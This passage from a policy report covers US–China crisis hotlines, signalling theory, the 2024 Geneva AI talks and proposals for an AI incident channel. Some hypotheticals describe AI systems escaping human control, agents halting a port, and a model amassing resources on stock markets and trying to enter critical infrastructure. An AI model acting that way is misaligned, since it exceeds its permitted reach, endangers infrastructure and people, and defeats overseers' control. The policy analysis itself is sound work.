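| Beijing sees no crisis | Answers in 2020 and January 2021; refusals of Austin in 2021, when there was no incident, and in 2023 | Silence in 2022, when Beijing was alarmed enough to cut military talks, and probably in 1999 |
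| The weaker side gains from secrecy | Silence in 2001, 2009 and 2016, over American surveillance | Milley's two calls; silence in 2022 and 2023, when China was far stronger than in 2001 |
| The facts are not yet known | Delays in 2001 and 2009, after sudden incidents | Silence in 2022, over a visit both sides saw coming; refusals in 2021 |
| Talking costs too much at home | Silence in 1999, 2022 and 2023, during very public disputes | Refusals in 2021, when the requests were private until American officials leaked them |

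No explanation fits every case, and the scores need careful interpretation. Almost any silence can look like a bid for leverage afterwards, so the explanation in the second row would be hard to disprove. The view that Beijing saw no crisis can also become circular if the only sign of Chinese alarm is that somebody answered. The 2020 case avoids this problem because Chinese fears had surfaced in Track 2 talks before Milley called.

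The Jamestown Foundation reports that China has repeatedly left calls from the Philippines unanswered. Since the Philippines is much weaker than China, this suggests that weakness relative to the caller is not the main reason for silence. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Chinese officials believe they can raise or lower tension with less capable states as they choose, so they give their forces a freer hand. That belief also leaves them little need for a hotline.

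Chinese officers can use the hotlines on the Indian border to call their counterparts immediately, which is evidence against a strict version of the argument about authority. Beijing can evidently delegate when it wants to, at least for local scuffles, so the need for approval is partly a choice.

Delays of a day or so seem to come mostly from the hierarchy, and perhaps from missing facts. The open refusals of 2021 and 2023 look more like political decisions. The answered calls suggest that fear can override both kinds of obstacle. This reading is reasonable, but it is based on only a few cases, and a few declassified Chinese documents could overturn it.

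#### 2020 and 2023

Comparing the autumn of 2020 with February 2023 is especially informative because the same line connected the same two militaries about two years apart. In 2020 Chinese officials thought an American attack might be close, and Milley was offering the reassurance they wanted. In 2023 American forces had already fired on an unmanned balloon, and there is no public sign that Beijing expected a further strike. Taking the call would have meant listening to Austin explain an action that Beijing was publicly condemning. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) reports that China typically prefers private, direct messages between the two governments when it is genuinely worried about escalation. The January 2021 call also fits, since Chen attributes Li's willingness to talk largely to Beijing's uncertainty about American politics. But the cases differed in other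 ways too. In 2020 the two militaries were still meeting and Milley's call was private, whereas China had suspended military talks before the balloon appeared, and the balloon was already a public quarrel. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

If governments answer crisis calls because they are afraid, a hotline is better suited to the port accident than it was to the balloon incident. Beijing would be the worried side and would probably want to hear from Washington. But the government with the information often has the least reason to be afraid. If a Chinese company's agents stopped a terminal in Los Angeles, Washington would be asking the questions, and Beijing, knowing that it had ordered nothing, might not see much to discuss. Something similar happened while the balloon was still in the air. American diplomats asked about it and, Chen writes, heard nothing at first.

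#### When Washington cut contact

Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, had planned to visit Beijing on 5 and 6 February 2023. He would have been the most senior American official there in more than four years. Washington postponed the trip because of the balloon, which Blinken said had "undermined the purpose of the trip", according to The Christian Science Monitor. A few days later, Beijing put off a call over the same balloon and blamed Washington for the lack of a "proper atmosphere".

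Washington also left the ransomware talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. President Putin had already complained that Americans ignored Russian inquiries about cyber incidents. In a more serious case, during the Korean War in 1950, Beijing warned indirectly that it would intervene if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. Freeman and McFarland write that Washington never asked Beijing whether to take the warning seriously, with calamitous results.

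None of these cases shows Washington ignoring an urgent call, which is more dangerous than postponing a visit. But the United States, which has no Communist Party hierarchy, has also broken off talks when contact looked like a reward for bad behaviour. This supports the explanation about political risk at home and, to a lesser extent, the one about leverage.

### Why a true message may not persuade

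Even if Beijing picks up, it must still decide whether to believe what it hears. In signalling theory, the study of when one party's message should change another's mind, a message is informative only if honest senders are more likely to send it than dishonest ones. "It was an accident" does badly on this test, because an attacker would also want Beijing to believe it. Economists call such messages cheap talk, since the sender loses nothing by sending them and isn't bound by them.

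Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little such a message can do. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that before Washington calls, Beijing puts the chance that the port stoppage was an accident at 30%. It expects 95% of innocent governments to say "it was an accident", but also 90% of attackers. Imagine 1,000 such incidents:

- In 300 of them the stoppage is an accident, and 285 of these governments say so.
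- In 700 it is an attack, and 630 of these governments say it was an accident.
- Beijing therefore hears the message 915 times, and it is true 285 times.

After the call, Beijing puts the chance of an accident at 0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90), or about 31%, up from 30% before it.

Suppose Washington sends evidence that Chinese engineers can check, such as company logs that match the port's own records to the second. Beijing expects this from 95% of innocent governments but only 20% of attackers, because convincing logs are hard to forge in a few hours. The evidence would arrive in 285 of 300 accidents and 140 of 700 attacks, so Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident would rise to 285 ÷ 425, or about 67%.

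In the same invented example, 15 of the 300 innocent governments (5%) fail to say it was an accident, compared with 70 of the 700 attackers (10%). If Beijing hears nothing, its belief in an accident therefore falls from 30% to about 18%. So the bare message is worth sending even though it persuades almost nobody, because silence would make an accident seem less likely.

Checkable evidence also creates a risk. If Beijing has come to expect it and none arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident drops to 15 ÷ 575, or less than 3%, so an honest government still waiting for the freight company's logs would look guilty. That government would do well to tell Beijing early when to expect the evidence, so that Beijing doesn't treat the delay as a sign of guilt.

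### Private messages in theory

In some mathematical models of this problem, words alone matter more than in the port example. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can give in or stand firm, but can also find allies, build arms or strike first. Words alone can then change what each side believes. But a state that is ready to fight has a reason to keep quiet about it, since a clear threat could lead the other side to take those steps. In Trager's model, war can break out because resolved states choose not to reveal their intentions, even when revealing them would have avoided it.

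In Trager's model, a quiet government may have decided to fight, so it is risky to treat silence as good news, even if the Jamestown Foundation's rule describes Beijing's past behaviour well.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) studies private reassurances that require a sacrifice from the sender. In its model, members of two groups meet in pairs, and each chooses peace or conflict. Mutual peace is worth 1 to each player and mutual conflict 0. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the victim loses *ℓ*. Some groups always attack. The others prefer peace if they believe the other side will choose it with a probability of at least *ℓ* ÷ (1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

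With *ℓ* = 1 and *g* = 0.4, again invented numbers, a normal player holds back only if it thinks the other is at least 62.5% likely to keep the peace. If Beijing followed this rule in the port case, and took an accident to mean that Washington was peaceful, its estimate would be 31% after the bare message, far below the threshold, and 67% with the checkable evidence, just above it. A modest gain in credibility can therefore change a decision if it moves the listener past the threshold.

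The reassurance works only when sending it requires a moderate sacrifice. If it requires too little, hostile groups copy it so often that it loses its meaning, and if it requires too much, nobody sends it. In between, peaceful groups sometimes send it after an encounter that seemed hostile, and hostile groups copy it just often enough to leave the listener undecided. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that this makes conflict between peaceful groups less likely to start, but doesn't shorten one that has already begun.

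The result changes if there is even a small chance that the private message becomes public, because one known success can then lock the two groups into lasting peace, or one known failure into lasting distrust. Back channels are therefore the better choice in this model unless the public is ready to forgive after a single success. The players know only what they think happened in the last encounter, and they remember that imperfectly, so the model fits a long feud better than a single night's crisis. The result still gives governments a serious reason to keep calls secret, and that secrecy is one reason outsiders know so little about whether hotlines work.

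Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite a 2004 model by Baliga and Sjöström in which cheap talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if very few states are determined to arm. A hotline is therefore likely to work best between governments that already have little suspicion of each other, which are also the governments that need it least.

#### Evidence from the Berlin crisis

Cold War records show what leaders have found persuasive. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) examines more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Washington and Moscow confronted each other over the city's status. It uses statistical learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large bodies of text, to compare Soviet statements and actions with the White House's assessments of Moscow's resolve.

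Material actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were noisier and harder to interpret. This is encouraging for hotlines, since private messages evidently influence officials even though the sender risks little by sending them. But the study measured judgments of Soviet resolve, so it is better evidence about whether officials believe a threat than about whether they believe an apology. It also suggests that Beijing would pay more attention to the freight agents disappearing from the port's system than to a promise that they would soon be gone.

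Denials may also affect the public. Survey experiments in the United States have found that people are less keen to retaliate when an accused government denies an attack than when it admits one, though this effect shrinks as the evidence of guilt gets stronger. A denial might make it a little easier for the attacked country's leader to wait for the facts, even if intelligence officials don't believe it.

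### A war game with telephones

Wheeler and colleagues ran two crisis simulations in Bahrain in February 2026. The participants were Indian and Pakistani, but the countries were fictional, with Yellow resembling India and Purple resembling Pakistan. Each game began with an explosion in Yellow that killed civilians, followed by a Yellow airstrike on a suspected terrorist compound in Purple. The players then took over for four rounds, with up to six actions per team in each round. Two senior officers could telephone each other. The organisers kept outside powers from stepping in because they wanted to see how the two sides would manage alone.

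In the first game, participants played the countries most like their own. Yellow called in the opening round to say it had not meant to harm the state of Purple. Purple's officer replied with a threat, "We'll restore our sovereignty come what may." Purple later refused a call from the country representing the United States, and Purple's leader told colleagues, "When strikes have to happen, phone calls are dead." Purple did not answer Yellow's call in the last round, and the game ended with no prospect of a ceasefire.

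For the second game, the participants swapped countries. The two officers spoke in every round, yet the fighting became more dangerous. Yellow struck an air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft, and Purple moved tactical nuclear weapons forward. In the last round, the teams agreed on a ceasefire. According to Wheeler and colleagues, they did so because, as nuclear war came closer, they worried less about the enemy's intentions and more about losing control of events. Swapping countries reinforced the players' hostile view of their rival, because they tended to play the rival as they already imagined it.

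The calls were badly timed in both games. Each team wanted to show strength before offering to talk, so the other side tended to receive the offer just after a missile attack. A Yellow officer in the first game thought Purple had done this and said it felt like a betrayal. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that communication without empathy can make escalation worse.

Their evidence for that is suggestive at best. There were only two games, and the players' roles changed along with their use of the telephone. The escalation may also have caused the calls, by giving the teams more reason to talk. And the telephone was useful in the end. The teams first discussed a ceasefire over it in the third round, and Purple called with its offer in the fourth.

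The organisers also chose to leave out accidents. Every strike in the games was deliberate, and the callers were trying to explain their intentions. In the port case, the caller would know that a company's software had done the damage, and the other side would not. The USS *Liberty* message of 1967 is a closer parallel. But the games still suggest that if Washington put its own cyber forces on alert that night while calling the stoppage an accident, Beijing might well give more weight to the alert.

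Lowther and Williams write in *Communicating With the Enemy During a Conflict* that signalling intent to an adversary in a crisis is "exceptionally hard and prone to failure", and they advise American decision makers to be sceptical of subtle messages. A hotline message should therefore probably be short and blunt.

### The limits of the record

The public record of US–China crisis calls covers about ten episodes over 25 years. Most accounts come from American officials, who had asked for the calls and were annoyed when they failed. Chinese sources are mostly ministry statements and articles by scholars. Wang Xue may be right that Beijing refuses calls on purpose, but this is a scholar's explanation of the policy, which is weaker evidence than a record of the decision.

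Successful calls are also easier to miss than refusals, which an irritated government may want to publicise. In February 2023, the White House told Moscow that President Biden was about to travel to Kyiv, which Russia was then attacking. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later disclosed the warning but would not describe it further. If the White House had said nothing, nobody outside the two governments would have known that the warning had worked.

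Two governments can keep talking while a hotline goes unanswered. Blinken told China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, that the balloon had violated American sovereignty while the two countries' defence ministers were not speaking. In 2001 the American ambassador eventually reached the Chinese foreign ministry. Leaders risk less by refusing a call on the defence link if they know that an embassy can pass on anything vital. This makes the refusals less alarming than they appear, although embassies could be too slow for a crisis that lasts only hours.

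None of the unanswered US–China calls led to war. The silences may have been mostly harmless, Beijing may have judged correctly when it could safely ignore a call, or it may have been luck, since none of those incidents left a government with only a few hours to decide whether more attacks were coming. The incidents don't show which explanation is right, and they are a poor guide to how either side would behave under that much pressure.

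### Track 2 as a fallback

Track 2 talks can continue when officials have stopped speaking, because the participants don't represent governments. In 2020, the Pentagon learned of Chinese worries through these talks. A hotline could have conveyed them only if a Chinese official had been willing to call and admit fear. Retired Chinese officers and scholars can raise such worries without committing their government, and their American counterparts can pass them on.

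Several of these forums are well connected. The U.S.-China Military-to-Military Initiative, formerly the Sanya Dialogue, brings together retired four-star generals and admirals, according to Freeman and McFarland. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* draws on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. The Chinese organiser was a foundation connected with the People's Liberation Army, and American defence agencies paid for the project, so both militaries had some reason to be interested in the results.

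Chen recommends such meetings because they require little commitment and let officers find out where the two sides use the same words differently. That could help with the disagreement over what counts as a crisis. The meetings would do less to ease the fear of emboldening American forces, which comes from a conflict of interest that both sides already understand.

Track 2 is a poor substitute for a hotline during a crisis. A retired admiral can't order a company to shut down its agents, and may not know that anything has happened. The admiral's Chinese friend can pass a message upwards, but it then goes through the same hierarchy that delays official calls. In the autumn of 2020 there was time to pass on worries this way, but there might not be when a port is at a standstill.

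Official talks can also survive bad relations if both governments keep them low-profile. Freeman and McFarland note that American and Chinese officials met regularly from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit to China in 1971, although neither government recognised the other. The meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but they are said to have reduced the risk of conflict at several points. Freeman and McFarland suggest holding similar meetings now and appointing a nonpartisan American coordinator who would stay in post when presidents change. They also point out that the United States has been weakening institutions that supported unofficial contacts, including the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace. Both worked at the institute before it closed, so they have a stake in the argument.

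## The US–China talks on AI risk, 2023–2025

American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but they held no second round that year or in 2025. The talks lapsed more quietly than most breakdowns in US–China contact so far, in which one government called and the other did not answer. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the Geneva delegates probably had little to do with that agreement.

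### The promise at Woodside

Presidents Biden and Xi promised the talks on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, at the summit where they also restored military communication. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which states that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), lists "government talks on AI" among several areas of dialogue and cooperation, without connecting them to risk or safety.

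This difference in wording left room for disagreement about the agenda. Beijing wanted to discuss American export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. At Woodside, Xi complained that such measures "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Talks about AI in general could cover chips, but Biden had a narrower agenda in mind. He told reporters that the two countries would "get our experts together" on risk and safety (transcript in Roll Call, *Press Conference*, 2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the promise a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear.

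American officials had hoped for more progress on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the summit set up no formal discussions on this. Instead, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep talking to China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, according to a New York Times report cited in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

Wang and Blinken agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first round of the AI talks. According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, American officials stressed beforehand that Washington's policies were not negotiable. These presumably included the export controls, the policy Beijing most wanted to change.

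### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

The White House published its account of the talks as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry posted its own account on a WeChat blog, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it.

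| Subject | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | AI should be "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Global governance | Keep building a global consensus | The United Nations should lead, and states should form a widely accepted framework and standards |
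| What next | The United States affirms the need for open lines of communication | Both sides reaffirm their commitment to what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The accounts agree that the two sides explained their approaches to AI risk and that AI brings benefits as well as dangers. The American statement does not mention the United Nations or China's complaint about export controls, and the Chinese statement does not mention the American complaint about misuse. It is unclear what misuse Washington meant. In a second Geopolitechs article, a former international lawyer who had taken part in several expert discussions on AI governance guesses that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

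Four people who attended the Geneva talks later gave a bleaker account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. The article also links the diplomatic effort to the idea of "a red phone for AI", but neither government's account of the talks mentions one.

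The meeting produced no joint statement, no procedure for reporting an AI incident and no date for a second round. If the freight company's agents had stopped the Chinese port that summer, officials would not have known from the Geneva talks whom to call or what to include in a notification. An American delegate who had met Yang might have tried him, but as a personal contact, not through a crisis channel. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published within three weeks of the meeting, Ruhl (2024) urged the two governments to set one up.

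### Diplomats and experts

Some analysts think the two governments sent the wrong people to meet each other. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

In 2024, the newsletter Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing had put the foreign ministry's North America department in charge of the talks, even though the ministry's arms control department negotiates on global AI governance. The newsletter took this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, and AI safety as secondary.

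The official lists of agencies make the contrast look less stark. The Chinese delegation also drew on the ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator, all of which presumably employ people who know the subject. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. But the lists name only the leaders, so they don't show how many technical experts each side brought or who did the talking.

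In their reported complaints, the four attendees described what the Chinese delegates said about runaway AI and chips, and did not blame the choice of ministry. Sullivan, who was not on the published list of leaders, said Chinese officials see an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", an explanation that would apply to any Chinese ministry. An arms control diplomat might have known more about AI risk, but would presumably have had the same instructions on export controls. Yang's role therefore looks more like a result of Beijing's priorities than a reason the talks went badly.

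Neither side listed its defence ministry among its participants, which limited what the delegates could settle about military AI. China-US Focus suggested that later rounds might include defence officials.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English text of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words. Both texts add that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China had never made such a statement about nuclear weapons before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

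The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, but in both texts it appears in a paragraph about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning explicit by adding "instead of AI".

The Lima statement is a narrow commitment that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had pledged human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records. If an AI program misread satellite data and reported incoming missiles, a president who trusted the report and ordered a launch would not break the Lima commitment, because a human made the decision. The 2022 pledge addresses the program that produced the warning. The Arms Control Association also points to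 research on nuclear dangers from AI that even pledges of this kind don't fully address.

The statement also provides no means of checking compliance and imposes no duty to report a malfunction. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", and he wanted to start with a simple principle.

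#### How Beijing came to agree

Two months earlier, at a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to sign a broader text. It called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2024). GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of about 100 countries supported the text, and that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment.

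A reporter asked Sullivan in Lima whether Beijing's position had moved. He replied that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps". Beijing may have found it easier to accept a promise about the decision itself than one about "all actions". It may also have preferred to give the promise directly to Washington. Neither government has confirmed either explanation.

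The negotiation most likely ran through the private channel between Sullivan and Wang, who had been left with the nuclear question after Woodside. The more formal route was in difficulty. heise online's *USA and China* reports that China had cancelled a meeting on nuclear arms control in July in protest at an American arms sale to Taiwan. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the President's Meeting* (2024), an official said that the two sides had been working towards the Lima meeting since Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, and praised his channel with Wang as a place for "difficult, low-profile conversations". If the two men were already discussing the wording in August, Beijing was considering a narrower text when it turned down the Seoul one.

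The Geneva talks probably contributed little to the nuclear commitment. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* says observers did not believe the talks had touched on nuclear decisions. Both governments' Lima texts give some credit to a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI, but they do so in a general sentence about AI risks, separate from the one containing the nuclear commitment.

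American officials also said the conversations about AI safety had helped bring about cooperation at the United Nations, where China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one that summer. The Geneva meeting took place two months after the American resolution, so it cannot have contributed to China's support for it, though earlier, less formal contacts may have. The meeting may have contributed to American support for the Chinese resolution.

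### Why no second round followed

Geopolitechs expected a second round because both governments had spoken of keeping in touch. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

The change of president is the usual explanation for why there was no second round. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that after Trump took office in January 2025, the second round "was never placed on the agenda". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department position behind it survived the transition, and attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. This is plausible, because Chhabra worked for the president and Center held his post only in an acting capacity, so the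 American side depended on two people who could easily be gone within a year.

No second round took place in the eight months before the transition, when Biden was still president, so the transition can't explain that gap. By November 2024 the talks do not seem to have been a priority. On the background call before the Lima summit, the official hoped to keep channels with China working, "law enforcement and mil-mil in particular", without naming AI. The White House summary of the summit likewise called for continued use of diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial and financial channels. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

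It is unclear whether either government proposed a date for further talks. If neither did, the lack of talks in 2025 differed from the silence during the balloon crisis, when Beijing refused a specific request to talk. A dialogue can lapse without anyone deciding to end it if no office is responsible for it. The two governments did not agree to resume talks until May 2026.

### Failure, first step or fact-finding

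Singer says the Geneva dialogue "failed to deliver meaningful progress", and the four attendees' disappointment supports his view. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) is more favorable, describing the outcomes of the AI talks as modest and the Lima commitment as the most significant advance. That commitment probably came through another channel, so this assessment may give Geneva too much credit.

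Chinese accounts tend to treat the meeting as a beginning. Fudan University calls it a "pivotal step" that formally established a dialogue between the governments. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, who proposed judging the meeting by whether the talks "continue into the future". By that test, the view that the meeting was a first step looked weak through 2025. The resumption of talks partly supports that view, though the new talks had to start with different American officials.

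A third view is that the meeting helped each side learn what the other thought. Geopolitechs called it "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still considered a calm conversation a success, given how tense relations were. In the author's experience, American experts wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks from advanced AI seriously, while Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI. The Chinese experts also doubted that Washington would regulate its own companies, because Congress had passed no law on AI and the coming election put Biden's executive order in doubt.

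This last reading fits the evidence best, although it also sets the lowest standard for success. The Americans learned that the Chinese delegation regarded runaway AI as a theoretical problem, and the Chinese learned that they could not trade safety promises for chips, an exchange that Singer says Washington rejected in 2024. This knowledge would not have helped much during an accident, but it was worth having before anyone tried to design a channel for handling one.

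What the Americans learned in Geneva soon went out of date. By May 2026, Singer reports, China was investing more in AI safety, and Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Unofficial meetings could pass on some of this, such as the long-running talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University that Brookings' *From Geneva* describes. But for two years there was no second round at which to ask the Chinese delegates again, and an American official who relied on what they had said in Geneva would have missed the change.

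## Proposals for an AI incident channel, 2021–2026

Before the Geneva meeting and throughout the two-year gap that followed, people outside the two governments worked on a narrower idea, a line each government could use to warn the other of an AI accident. The early papers mostly argued that such a line should exist. The 2026 plans specify which offices would run it and what information they would exchange. The plans differ most on whether the military should take part.

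### From warships to chatbots

The first proposals were modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at close quarters. If a software fault sends a drone boat towards a foreign destroyer, however, the destroyer's captain has no crew to hail. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a version of the agreement for autonomous military systems. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, also suggested such an agreement, according to Ruhl.

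CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), published a month after the balloon incident, urged the two countries to move from separate statements to shared confidence-building measures. The same year, OpenAI and a security lab at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on such measures for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The measures in its proceedings included crisis hotlines and incident sharing.

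Ruhl's 2024 article covers both military and civilian systems, with an example of each. In the military example, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon wants to tell Beijing that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the civilian example, China learns that a leading AI company in a third country has trained a system that is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither Washington nor Beijing is at fault in the second case, and they may have only minutes to act together. The people on the line would need to know how to respond to a misbehaving model, which is a lot to expect of military hotline staff.

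Ruhl would settle for an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. This would need no new equipment, but existing habits of using those lines would carry over. He also borrows from a US–Soviet agreement of 1971, which stressed using the hotline after an accident with nuclear weapons and covered warnings of planned missile launches. By analogy, each government might give notice of large AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. This asks much more of governments than reporting accidents does. Outsiders can see a missile launch but mostly cannot see a training run, so giving notice of a run would tell a competitor something it might not otherwise learn.

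### A civilian channel

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings quoted by Tech Policy Press, had wanted the summit to open official channels on AI risks and allow limited sharing of information about incidents. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how Karson Elmgren of IAPS and two other Americans were in China about two weeks before the summit, arguing that AI systems might escape human control.

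After the summit, Elmgren and Koh set out a provisional design for a notification channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. One example they give is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone who holds them run the model. The stopped port would probably also qualify, but agents that quietly misrouted containers for three weeks might not, at least until they caused a shortage of important goods.

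Both governments would use the channel voluntarily and only to share technical facts. They could not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy, and they would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. This last rule is hard to apply in the port case because Beijing doesn't know whether the incident is hostile and needs the channel to find out. The rule makes more sense if it applies to the sender, so that Washington can use the channel for anything it believes to be an accident, whatever Beijing suspects. The ban on assigning blame also needs an exception, since the most valuable part of the notice is the admission that an American company's software did the damage.

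#### Who would run it

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the US State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link with Moscow. In China, the foreign ministry could lead together with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and assesses AI models before release. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes the CAC as the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. The CAC also oversees CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, so a notice sent to the CAC could reach technicians without first going through a minister.

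Asia Society is less hopeful about finding a good host. It lists nine American bodies with some part in governing advanced AI and concludes that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for discussing risk with a rival. It sees a similar problem in China. This unclear responsibility would hurt a negotiation more than a notification channel, whose staff only have to pass on facts, though they would still need to know which of the other eight bodies to contact outside working hours.

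Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they expect political quarrels to disrupt military ones more easily. Past incidents give this expectation only limited support. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel points out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change as well as military talks. After the air collision of 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry, the proposed host, took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.

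The proposals also criticise the existing lines. Their stronger objection concerns expertise, since an officer on the defence telephone link might accurately relay a sentence about autonomous agents without knowing whether it was alarming. Their objection to the link's 48-hour notice rule is weaker, because the rule does not apply in a crisis.

#### Three tiers

A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. Elmgren and Koh draw on the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, which separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is often informal and continues whether or not anything has gone wrong. A report follows a specific event that meets set criteria and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. Elmgren and Koh use "notification" instead of "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like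 regulation.

At ports, information sharing might mean a monthly exchange about how booking agents misbehave. Notification would follow when agents got into the crane system, and response would mean getting them out.

#### Secrets and concessions

Any notice reveals something to its recipient. If thieves stole an American company's model, Chinese intelligence would learn from a notice that a stolen copy existed, and perhaps where to look for it. The design limits the damage by restricting notices to facts about the incident and by letting each government stay silent when a case would reveal too much. However, governments could then choose not to report the kind of theft that Elmgren and Koh want the channel to handle.

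The port notice is easier to send. It has to include network addresses, times and a list of what the agents changed, and much of this is already in the port's logs. It can leave out how the model works. Sending it would be harder if the agents had exploited a flaw in software that American ports also use, because Washington would have to choose between telling Beijing at once and repairing its own ports first.

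American officials may also worry that Beijing will want something in return for taking part, as it wanted relief from export controls in Geneva. Elmgren and Koh answer that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. They cite two signs that both might: an American executive order on advanced models, which followed Anthropic's limited release of its model Mythos, and China's 2025 emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) adds that Beijing probably thinks an uncontrollable model is more likely to come from an American lab than from a Chinese one. If so, Beijing has more to gain from early warnings than Washington does, and is in a weak position to demand concessions for accepting them.

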